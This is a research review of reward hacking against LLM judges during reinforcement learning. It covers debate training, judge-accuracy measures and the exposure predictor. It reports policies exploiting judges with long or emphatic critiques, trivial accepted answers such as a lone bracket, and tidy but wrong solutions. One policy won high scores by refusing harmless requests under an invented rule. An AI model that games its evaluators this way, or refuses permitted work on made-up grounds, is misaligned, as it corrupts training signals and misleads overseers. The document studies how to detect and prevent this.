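The critic is rewarded for winning whether or not the solution is right. Its default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that mattered. Early in training it often conceded, but later it rarely did. The reward also overrode the proposer's prompt. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give wrong answers, it still reached a similar peak accuracy in training. They call this a mild test because a prompt is easier to override than a learned tendency to deceive.

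In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. They think that debate training leads players to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Even with the word limit, the critiques contained bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge recognise a catastrophic flaw. The limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

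Brown-Cohen and Kenton tolerate a dishonest critic as long as the proposer's answers improve. This can work if the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, a difference measured by Youden's J. If the critic persuades the judge to reject half of the right answers, but the judge also rejects 90% of the wrong ones, J is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, and right answers earn more reward on average. If the critic persuades the judge to reject nearly every answer, right and wrong answers earn about the same reward and the proposer has little to learn from.

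Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) seem to have observed the first case in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. In their longer protocol, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and condemn it in the last turn, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The proposer's accuracy still kept rising. With this judge, it stayed between the accuracy reached by training with the judge alone and that reached by training on true answers. These results come from a single random seed.

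The two groups also disagree about whether the critic has to be trained. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone. Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which a fixed critic may do better than a trained one, which would weaken the case for training the critic.

### Errors that proposer, critic and judge share

Debate can help only if the critic raises an objection that the judge would have missed. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the proposer and critic are the same model and the judge comes from the same family, so all three may hold the same misconception. If they do, the critic has no true objection to the wrong answer. When the proposer writes the right answer, the critic is likely to call it a mistake and the judge is likely to agree, so debate could make the reward worse on such a question.

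Many errors are not of this kind. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic separately, using true answers, on solutions from a frozen model. When rewarded for classifying the solutions as right or wrong, the critic learned to do so reasonably well, which suggests that the policy can learn to recognise many errors that a similar model makes. When rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too noisy to learn from or too hard to persuade.

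*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) derives a limit on debate by modelling each debater's knowledge as a subspace of its internal representations. The advantage of debate depends on the angles between these subspaces, and when the debaters have identical training data, debate reduces to ordinary AI feedback. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, however, debate helped even though the debaters shared all their weights. The results may be compatible, because Young's model concerns differences in knowledge, while the gain in the experiment may come from removing the benefit of persuasive tricks.

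*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker judge, without training any of the models. In the baseline, the proposer defended its answer unopposed. The table shows the gain in macro-F1 from adding a critic. Macro-F1 measures the judge's accuracy, giving equal weight to right and wrong answers. The last two columns come from their post *When does debate help a weak judge* and show the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it checked the claims.

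| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

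In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points. In the last two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. In one case, the critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge rejected the objection, citing a special case for zero that the program did not contain.

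A developer can check both conditions on a small labelled sample before training, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The first condition is also about the critic's accuracy, not whether its errors are independent of the proposer's.

A judge that starts out with the wrong belief may also be hard to move. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this problem in weaker AI models but not in humans. In *Who Convinced Whom* (2026), three models discussed questions without a judge. Their majority answer after the final round was little better than a vote before the discussion. They also agreed unanimously on a wrong answer more often than when each model revised its answer alone. That protocol has no critic rewarded for disagreeing, so the result doesn't carry over directly to debate training.

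The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a debate design that allows for the judge's errors. It would let the critic overwrite the judge's answers on a small fixed share of questions. With ideal players, the proposer could then win only with an argument that survives any set of errors up to that share. The proposal is theoretical and concerns human judges. It also has the same weakness as an audit set, because trained debaters can steer the argument towards questions the judge gets wrong, even if those make up only 1% of ordinary questions.

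### Whether every fixed judge gives way

Brown-Cohen and Kenton base the general claim on their finding that every policy they trained with a judge alone learned to hack it, but those runs covered one family of judges and one kind of task. When Wells and colleagues trained with a judge alone, the proposer's accuracy rose throughout, although the runs were short and the problems fairly easy for the policy. An answer key is also a fixed source of reward, and Kenton and colleagues saw no collapse with it. But they measured accuracy with the same key, so they could not have detected a policy that reached right answers by faulty reasoning.

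*Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) provides the clearest counterexamples. Lyu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on maths problems against judges that compared each answer with a reference. Some of these judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". To make the policy likely to try such tricks, they first fine-tuned it on data containing 14 of them. Even so, the policy exploited the judge within 300 steps in only 12 of 33 runs, all on hard problems. One judge, xVerify, accepted each trick on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it in six runs.

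These judges had an easier task than a reference-free judge, and the exploit count covers only the 14 known tricks. A 300-step run also can't refute a claim about what happens eventually. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers contained any of the tricks. At that rate, with 256 answers per step, even a judge that accepted every trick would reward one about once in 36 steps. In the runs where exploitation occurred, the policy had first collected at least 234 such rewards. Collecting that many at the starting rate would take more than 8,000 steps, though the rate would probably grow during training, and a more capable policy might find other tricks much sooner.

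## Which measurements of a judge predict reward hacking

Policies learn to exploit some judges within twenty training steps, while other judges stay reliable for most of a run, so developers would like to know in advance which kind they have. Three experiments from 2026 each measured a set of judges, trained policies against them, and then graded the policies by a standard that was not used as reward. One experiment covers open-ended requests and the other two cover maths problems.

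### Nearly equal agreement and opposite results

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as their gold standard. It scored answers from a variety of models, and the team fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these examples to give the same scores. Some of these judges output a score immediately. Others reason first, and most of those learned to do so by imitating the gold standard's written reasoning (distillation).

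Before using the judges in training, the researchers measured each judge's agreement with the gold standard. Fine-tuning raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement, measured by alpha, from 0.42 to 0.88. They then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using the judges' scores as reward, and had the gold standard grade the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

| Judge | Alpha with gold standard | Gold standard's scores for the policies |
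|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 0.897 | Fall late in training |
| 8B, copied long reasoning | 0.893 | Rise throughout |
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fall late in training |
| 8B, learned to reason without copying | 0.860 | Fall late in training |
| 8B, copied medium reasoning | 0.860 | Mixed |
| 4B, copied long reasoning | 0.859 | Rise throughout |
| 4B, learned to reason without copying | 0.851 | Fall late in training |
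| 8B, copied brief reasoning | 0.799 | Fall late in training |

A developer choosing by alpha would prefer the 14B judge without reasoning (0.878) to the 4B judge that copied long reasoning (0.859). Policies trained against either judge ended up with nearly the top score from that judge. But the gold standard's scores rose, peaked and then collapsed for policies trained against the 14B judge. They kept rising for policies trained against the 4B judge, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

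Differences of 0.02 in alpha may well be noise, but no cut-off in alpha separates the good outcomes in the table from the bad ones. The policies hacked the judge with the highest alpha. Two of the 8B judges have the same alpha, but the one that had copied medium-length reasoning trained better policies than the one that had copied none.

Other precautions did not help much either. Among the judges without reasoning, larger ones delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, much as Gao and colleagues found for reward models. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point did not prevent the collapse at any of the four strengths tested.

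### An exploit that also fooled the gold standard

The rising scores did not come from better answers. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge, and in all of them the policy refused a harmless request, cited an invented rule against it and praised its own refusal. The gold standard gave these answers high scores, even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to target this pattern.

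The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, between the much larger DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a pairwise reasoning judge, learned a different exploit and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. Policies that started from Qwen models scored lower.

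The policies trained against the best reasoning judges were therefore hacking too, and the measurement meant to detect this did not. A developer relying on gpt-oss-120b would have seen scores rise on new prompts, and then a strong result on a public benchmark that used a different judge. The developer could have discovered the hacking by reading a few outputs.

The exploit may have carried over to the gold standard because the distilled judges copied its blind spots along with its reasoning, so a policy searching for flaws in a judge also found flaws in the gold standard. This is an inference, but the judges that learned to reason without copying support it. They had almost the same alpha as the distilled judges, but the exploits that worked on them did not work on the gold standard.

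Alternatively, simple tricks may not fool judges that reason well, so the policy has to find stronger ones that work on many models. The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which played no part in training, and this supports the second explanation. However, GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b and may share some of its flaws. It would help to separate the explanations if a judge were trained on the reasoning of an unrelated model, and the policies trained with that judge were then tested to see which checkers they fool.

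Under either explanation, gpt-oss-120b was a poor held-out check. It never supplied the reward directly, but it influenced the policy through the judge trained on its scores. It did detect hacking of the non-reasoning judges, even though they were also trained on its scores. If a related checker's scores fall while the reward rises, the policy is probably hacking the judge. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have exploited errors the two models share.

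### Judge accuracy and how far a policy can fool it

An answer key avoids this problem. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The judges were eight off-the-shelf models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, used in 12 judge-policy pairings. Each judge output yes or no for whether a solution's final answer was correct, with no reference answer and no reasoning beforehand. The reward rose with the probability the judge assigned to "yes". The paper used the answer key only to measure the results.

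For each pairing, Wang found the cut-off at which the judge accepted 80% of the policy's right answers before training, and kept it fixed. From the false-positive rate at this cut-off, Wang calculates how much of the judge's remaining resistance the policy has overcome:

fooled fraction = (current false-positive rate − initial rate) ÷ (1 − initial rate)

The fraction is 0 if the judge accepts the same share of wrong answers as before training and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. For example, the 7B Qwen judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training and 47% in steps 101 to 150, so its fooled fraction was 0.31 ÷ 0.84, or 0.37. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which answered 33% of new problems correctly before training.

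| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Fooled fraction | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
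| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |

Judges with a higher AUC were generally fooled less often. Across all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. This interval is somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats the pairings as independent, although they share judges and policies. Even the best judge was accepting about half of all wrong answers by the end, so in this experiment AUC predicted only how badly a judge would fail.

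Judges with similar AUCs could still have very different fooled fractions. With the larger policy, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 0.6B both had an AUC of about 0.70, but their fooled fractions were 0.80 and 0.98. Size didn't predict the fooled fraction any better across families, since the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. The most resistant judge belonged to the same family as the policies, which is some evidence that a shared lineage doesn't by itself make a judge easy to fool, though this judge was also the most accurate.

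Most of the accepted wrong answers were ordinary, fluent solutions, and the policies used no special tricks. Wang classified 220 of these answers and found that 127 used the wrong approach and 54 contained an arithmetic error. Policies often give such answers before training, so they don't need to discover them.

### What the answer key changed

Training with judge rewards did not make either policy noticeably better at new problems. Averaged over repeated runs, accuracy never rose by more than four points with any judge. To test whether the judges were the cause, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges probably limited its improvement. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its lack of progress is weak evidence about the judges. However, its accuracy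 collapsed when it was trained with the weaker judges, and this did not happen with the answer key.

The experiment also showed that accuracy on training samples can overstate how much a policy has learned. During training, a policy draws its answers at random according to its own probabilities. After 50 steps with the 3B Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy on answers sampled this way had risen by 23 points. When it always picked the most probable token, the gain was 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Training had mostly made the policy more consistently give the answers it already favoured. The same thing happened early in training with the answer key as reward.

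### Judge skill or the gap between judge and policy

Wang designed these pairings to address a dispute about what determines the pace of reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues hold that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. If they are right, a judge that was safe for one policy may be unsafe for a more capable one, and developers will need better judges as policies improve. The alternative is that the judge's own skill matters and the policy's hardly does, in which case a developer can validate a judge once and reuse it.

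When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the policy hacked it faster. This fits both explanations, because weakening the judge lowers its skill and also reduces its advantage over the policy. To tell them apart, Wang defined the gap as

capability gap = log(AUC ÷ (1 − AUC)) − log(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

where AUC is the judge's and accuracy is the policy's, both before training. The 3B Qwen judge has an AUC of 0.844 with the smaller policy, which is right 33% of the time, so the gap is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. Wang then compared pairings in which the less skilled judge had the larger advantage over its policy.

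| Pairing | Capability gap | Judge's AUC | Steps until fooled fraction reached 0.5 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B judge, 0.5B policy | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 7B judge, 1.5B policy | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 1.5B judge, 0.5B policy | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 3B judge, 1.5B policy | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |

The 0.5B policy hacked the 3B judge 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy hacked the 7B judge. If the gap between judge and policy determined how quickly hacking occurs, the 0.5B policy should have taken at least as long. The comparison in the last two rows is also evidence against this explanation.

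These are only two comparisons, with two to four runs in each pairing, and the 12 pairings together do not establish whether AUC or the gap is the better predictor. The time until the fooled fraction reached 0.3 had a rank correlation of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and both intervals include zero. The interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from 0.00 to 0.91. The eventual fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the gap, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The results lean towards the judge's skill as the better predictor, but the gap could still matter.

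Comparing the two policies against the same judge doesn't resolve it either. The larger policy took about half as many steps as the smaller one to bring the 7B judge's fooled fraction to 0.5, but about the same number to bring it to 0.3. Against the 3B judge, the larger policy was slower. Wang notes that Gao and colleagues also saw little difference between policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, though they mentioned other internal findings that suggested otherwise.

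A more serious limitation is that nearly all of Wang's judges were larger than the policies they judged. The exception, Qwen3 0.6B, was only slightly weaker than its policy, solving 58.5% of the problems to the policy's 61%. It was hacked about as quickly as the 1.5B Qwen judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the policy became more skilled than the judge early in training. Both groups could be right if the judge's own skill matters most while it is better than the policy, and the gap between judge and policy starts to matter once the policy is better, but neither experiment tests this.

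One result from Kenton and colleagues suggests that a judge's initial accuracy may matter less than how quickly that accuracy declines during training. With an extra round of debate, their weakened judge started out less accurate than the standard judge but declined at a similar rate, and the policy trained with it became nearly as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge. Measuring the rate of decline requires some training, so auditing the judge alone isn't enough.

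### Exposure

AUC is a property of a judge's verdicts on a whole set of answers, whereas policies exploit particular flaws. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which of the 14 patterns of worthless answer in their experiment a policy would exploit first. They call their predictor exposure:

exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a policy writes 256 outputs per step. One pattern appears in 4% of them, and the judge accepts it half the time. Another appears in 0.3%, but the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

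| | Share of outputs | Judge's acceptance rate | Rewarded outputs per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common pattern | 4% | 50% | 5.1 |
| More accepted pattern | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |

The policy gets rewarded for the common pattern about seven times as often as for the 90% pattern, so GRPO reinforces the common pattern sooner, even though an audit of the judge alone would rate the 90% pattern as the greater danger. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, exploitation began once a pattern had earned a few hundred rewards, and the number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. Their fitted formula puts the start of exploitation at about step 50 for the common pattern and about step 410 for the 90% pattern, which is after their 300-step runs ended.

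To measure exposure before training, they tested each pattern on the judge with 471 problems and drew 4,000 outputs from the starting policy on each set of training problems, about 5% of the number in one training run. The policy wrote each of the 14 patterns too rarely on its own for exploitation to begin, so they first added the patterns to its fine-tuning data. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares so that every pattern appeared at every level.

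In all 12 runs in which the policy exploited the judge, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the judge's acceptance rate for a pattern multiplied by the pattern's frequency in the policy's outputs. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in six of the runs and the highest frequency in two. In five runs it had neither, and only exposure identified it.

Lyu and colleagues also tested how well each measure separated exploited patterns from the rest, using the AUC over all combinations of run and pattern for the four main judges.

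| Measure before training | AUC for predicting exploitation |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| Judge's acceptance rate for the pattern | 0.937 |
| Share of the policy's outputs with the pattern | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers | 0.379 |

The comparison in the last row is somewhat unfair to accuracy. A judge has one accuracy and 14 acceptance rates, so accuracy can't distinguish between patterns in the same run. At best it could identify the vulnerable judges, and with only four judges, its result below 0.5 could easily be chance. Most of the improvement over accuracy comes from simply testing the judge on the patterns. Accounting for how often the policy writes them adds 0.037 (interval 0.020 to 0.055).

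Accuracy was misleading in one case, however. Developers had fine-tuned one judge from another to check maths answers. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on ordinary answers from 93% to 98%, but also made it accept one kind of empty answer on 63% of problems, up from 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

### Why exploitation happened only on hard prompts

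Each of the four main judges provided the reward in training runs on hard problems, which the policy initially solved once or twice in eight attempts, and in runs on easy problems, which it initially solved five to seven times. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse happened in none.

GRPO scores each output relative to others in its group, which can explain this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of outputs on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones. A pattern accepted 50% of the time therefore does better than the average output on a hard problem and worse on an easy one. Its average advantage is its acceptance rate minus the average rate, divided by the standard deviation, or about (0.50 − 0.21) ÷ 0.41 = 0.7 on hard problems and (0.50 − 0.64) ÷ 0.48 = −0.3 on easy ones.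 GRPO would therefore reinforce the same flaw on hard problems and suppress it on easy ones. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average advantage by how often the policy produced the pattern, the AUC for predicting exploitation rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. But the mechanism gives developers a reason to audit a judge on the hardest prompts they plan to use, where the policy has few good answers to compete for reward with answers that exploit the judge's flaws. They would need to report those results separately, because an average over all prompts would hide the difference between hard and easy ones.

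### What exposure can't predict

The fine-tuning limits what these experiments show, because planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the examples, far more than an ordinary dataset would contain. Without them, no pattern took hold within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues partly addressed this with six more runs in which they planted only two patterns, making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the patterns so that exposure predicted one and either the acceptance rate or the frequency predicted the other. Exposure predicted the correct pattern in all six runs.

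They also repeated four runs with a simple rule that rejected one of the patterns, as if a developer had patched the judge. The predictions they recorded beforehand were right for three of the four. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited first, but this delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps because the policy switched to another pattern.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often than the first took hold later, and in some cases replaced it. Once most outputs in a group contain an accepted exploit, only an exploit with a higher acceptance rate can earn an above-average score. The judge's acceptance rate may therefore matter more in long runs than exposure at the start suggests.

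The developer also has to know what to look for. The refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b combined several moves and became dominant only after 700 steps or more. The starting policy presumably almost never combined them all, so even a developer who had looked for the combination would have measured an exposure near zero.

Wang's policies are at the other extreme. The smaller one initially got about 50 of its 64 answers per step wrong. The 7B Qwen judge, with a false-positive rate of 16%, would accept about eight of those, and the 1.5B judge, with a rate of 45%, about 22. These wrong answers don't all follow a single pattern, so the comparison with exposure is loose. But the number accepted may explain why hacking began within a few dozen steps in many of those runs without any planted examples.

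### What accuracy does and does not predict

The experiments tested judges of different quality, which makes their results easier to reconcile. Wang's judges had AUCs from 0.68 to 0.89, and over that range the more accurate ones were clearly harder to fool. Lyu and colleagues' four main judges were all at least 93% accurate, and Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned judges nearly all had an alpha above 0.85. Among judges this good, differences in accuracy did not show which ones were safe. A developer can therefore reject a judge for low accuracy, but can't conclude that a judge is safe because its accuracy is high.

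Accuracy also doesn't separate random errors from systematic ones that a policy can learn to trigger. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that random errors did less harm than systematic ones at similar accuracy.

A judge's accuracy is also not enough to predict how much a policy will learn from it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) compared judges that mark each criterion as true or false with judges that rate it from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate but produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings give fewer tied scores within a group, so GRPO has more differences to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* similarly argues that scores must be spread out as well as accurate. In some of its experiments,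 a less accurate reward trained a better policy than the ground truth did.

However, Zhang and colleagues graded the policies with gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family as the judge. When the judge was weaker and from a different family, ratings produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons. The benefit of ratings may depend on a capable judge, or the grader may share some of the same-family judge's preferences.

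A better predictor than AUC may exist, but nobody has yet confirmed one for reference-free judges. Wang screened 11 measures on the first eight pairings. One was the share of the variation in scores within a group that correctness does not explain, which is close to what GRPO responds to. Its correlation with the eventual fooled fraction was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC, but it failed a check that left out the Llama judge. Another measure, how steeply the chance of being right rises with the judge's score, also reached 0.95 and passed that check. Wang then used this second measure to predict the order of three new judges, fixing the prediction in advance. It ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUC ordered all three correctly. A random guess would get all three right one time in six.

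## Whether the shared errors come from common training or from judging a visible answer

Two judges that accept the same wrong answer may have learned the same false belief, or each may be able to answer the question correctly alone but find the wrong answer convincing when shown it. A developer needs to know which, because a judge with different training would help in the first case and a different way of judging would help in the second. Zhou (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*.

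### A policy trained on its own verdicts

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, was both policy and judge on GSM8K, the school-level problems that Wang also used. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, then judged each answer without a reference answer. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the policy to prefer the accepted ones using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The main runs had two rounds.

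Zhou turned off the policy's thinking mode and made it answer in a terse format. This kept its accuracy at about 20%, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. With step-by-step reasoning, the policy got 84% of similar problems right. During training, a program checked the policy's final answers to 1,319 test questions against the answer key. Neither the judge nor the training used the results.

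Across three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to an average of 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. Three further rounds did not change this pattern. When Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with the answer key in the same loop, the gap between pass rate and accuracy stayed within a point of where it began and accuracy rose by three points, so the judge's verdicts had caused the gap to widen. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were neatly laid out but had wrong arithmetic. They were shorter on average than before training, so the policy was not exploiting a preference for length.

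### How large the gap can become

The gap between the judge and the truth follows from Collot and colleagues' formula for the pass rate. Subtracting accuracy from it, and writing the true-positive rate as 1 minus the false-negative rate (the share of right answers the judge rejects), leaves

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

Before training, accuracy was 0.209, the false-positive rate was 0.651 and the false-negative rate was 0.036. From these, the formula gives a gap between pass rate and accuracy of 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507, which matches the measured gap of 0.716 − 0.209. After training, Zhou reports a false-positive rate of 0.906 for the run with the least inflation, and the formula gives a gap of about 0.72. The average gap over the three runs was 0.735.

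The gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy is largest when the judge accepts every answer, where it equals 1 − accuracy. Training brought the gap to 93% of that ceiling. Zhou calls the ceiling falsifiable, but it simply follows from the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 100%. The gap could exceed it only in the version that uses accuracy from before training, and only if accuracy then fell. The ceiling is still useful for interpreting small gaps. When the policy reasoned step by step, the gap was only 9 points, but the maximum possible was 16, and the judge was accepting 54% of the wrong answers.

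Zhou also proposes a risk score that a developer can compute before training. The score is the false-positive rate times (1 − accuracy), which equals the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted. It separates runs with reasoning from those without reasonably well, but it does worse among four sizes of Qwen3, each acting as its own judge on 128 test questions.

| Model size | Accuracy before | False-positive rate before | Risk score | Gap after |
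|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.180 | 0.673 | 0.55 | 0.635 |
| 4B | 0.305 | 0.652 | 0.45 | 0.609 |
| 8B | 0.320 | 0.441 | 0.30 | 0.620 |
| 14B | 0.422 | 0.608 | 0.35 | 0.531 |

The 8B model has the lowest risk score but the second-largest gap. It was the strictest judge before training, and by the end it accepted 93% of wrong answers. Ranking the four sizes by the policy's error rate alone would have worked better.

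A developer can also act on such a check during training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), researchers used GRPO to train a small Qwen model against a verifier that accepted hacks as readily as right answers. By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's outputs, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited accepted outputs and used the results to correct the training, correctness rose instead, even if they audited only a quarter of the accepted outputs. An audit used this way becomes part of the reward, so the developer needs a second audit to measure the outcome.

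### How other judges scored the hacked answers

Zhou scored the 4B policy's answers with judges that were not used in training. The last column shows the fooled fraction, Wang's measure of the share of a judge's initial resistance that the policy has overcome.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% | 0.73 |
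| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama, all must accept | 44% | 55% | 0.20 |

The policy also fooled Gemma and Llama, which it never trained against, so it wasn't exploiting quirks of one judge. But this result fits both explanations. The families may have learned the same mistakes from similar data, or they may all too readily accept tidy solutions. Llama was much harder to fool than Gemma, so the families don't share the weakness equally.

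In the mildest of three runs, the panel that required unanimity still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, hardly fewer than Llama alone. The average over the three runs was 65%. If the three judges had erred independently in the mildest run, they would still have accepted about 47% (0.91 × 0.92 × 0.57). Most of the panel's failure therefore comes from its members' leniency, and correlation between their errors adds about eight points. Gorbett and colleagues' comparison of model families supports the same conclusion.

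With the panel as the reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges, but accuracy did not change. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3 14B, which Zhou kept out of this reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

Zhou explains this with a simple model in which each judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible. Unanimity, majority voting and averaging then all amount to setting a threshold for plausibility, and a policy can pass any of them by making its wrong answers more plausible. The argument is sound if all the judges respond to one common quality, but Llama's small rise suggests that they only roughly do.

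### Answering before judging

Zhou then told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure. It still accepted 71.9% of the hacked wrong answers, down from 89% with the usual instructions. Another version made the judge write down its own final answer before any comparison, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. This cut the false-positive rate to 1.2%. These figures come from 128 answers, about 90 of them wrong, so the judge accepted roughly 64 wrong answers in the first version and one in the second.

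Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem gave almost the same result on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers. A Llama judge that answered first accepted only 3.5% of wrong answers.

The judge had the same weights, and therefore the same training, in all these tests. If training had taught it the wrong answers it accepted, it would have given many of them itself when it answered first. But it solved 93% of the problems and almost never made the policy's mistake. Errors learned in common training can therefore explain only a small part of the 71.9%. The rest depends on the judge evaluating an answer without first committing to its own. The policy's answer was still in the prompt when the judge committed first, so its presence alone does not explain the errors.

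Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, reported a related finding for 11 other models: the link between answering a question correctly and judging another model's answer to it well was usually weak. After controlling for whether the judged answer was right, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. Giving each judge its own earlier answer as a reference raised the correlation by 0.35 on average. Zheng and colleagues had already noticed that GPT-4 misjudged answers to some maths problems it could solve.

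However, Zhou's comparison changed more than the order of the steps. The judge that answers first accepts a response if it matches its own answer, while the ordinary judge gives a score. The judge that answers first may also have reasoned for longer. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, whereas in a later experiment with a Gemma policy, the model that answered first had thinking mode on and could write up to 2,048. If the main experiment had a similar difference, extra reasoning explains part of the improvement. A comparison with equal token limits would settle this.

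Some evidence suggests that matching matters. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested a procedure in which a model writes questions about a response, answers them independently and then judges the response against its answers. Recall in detecting errors rose only from 55% to 59%. A misleading response can still influence the result, because the model sees the response when it writes the questions and the procedure ends in an overall judgment.

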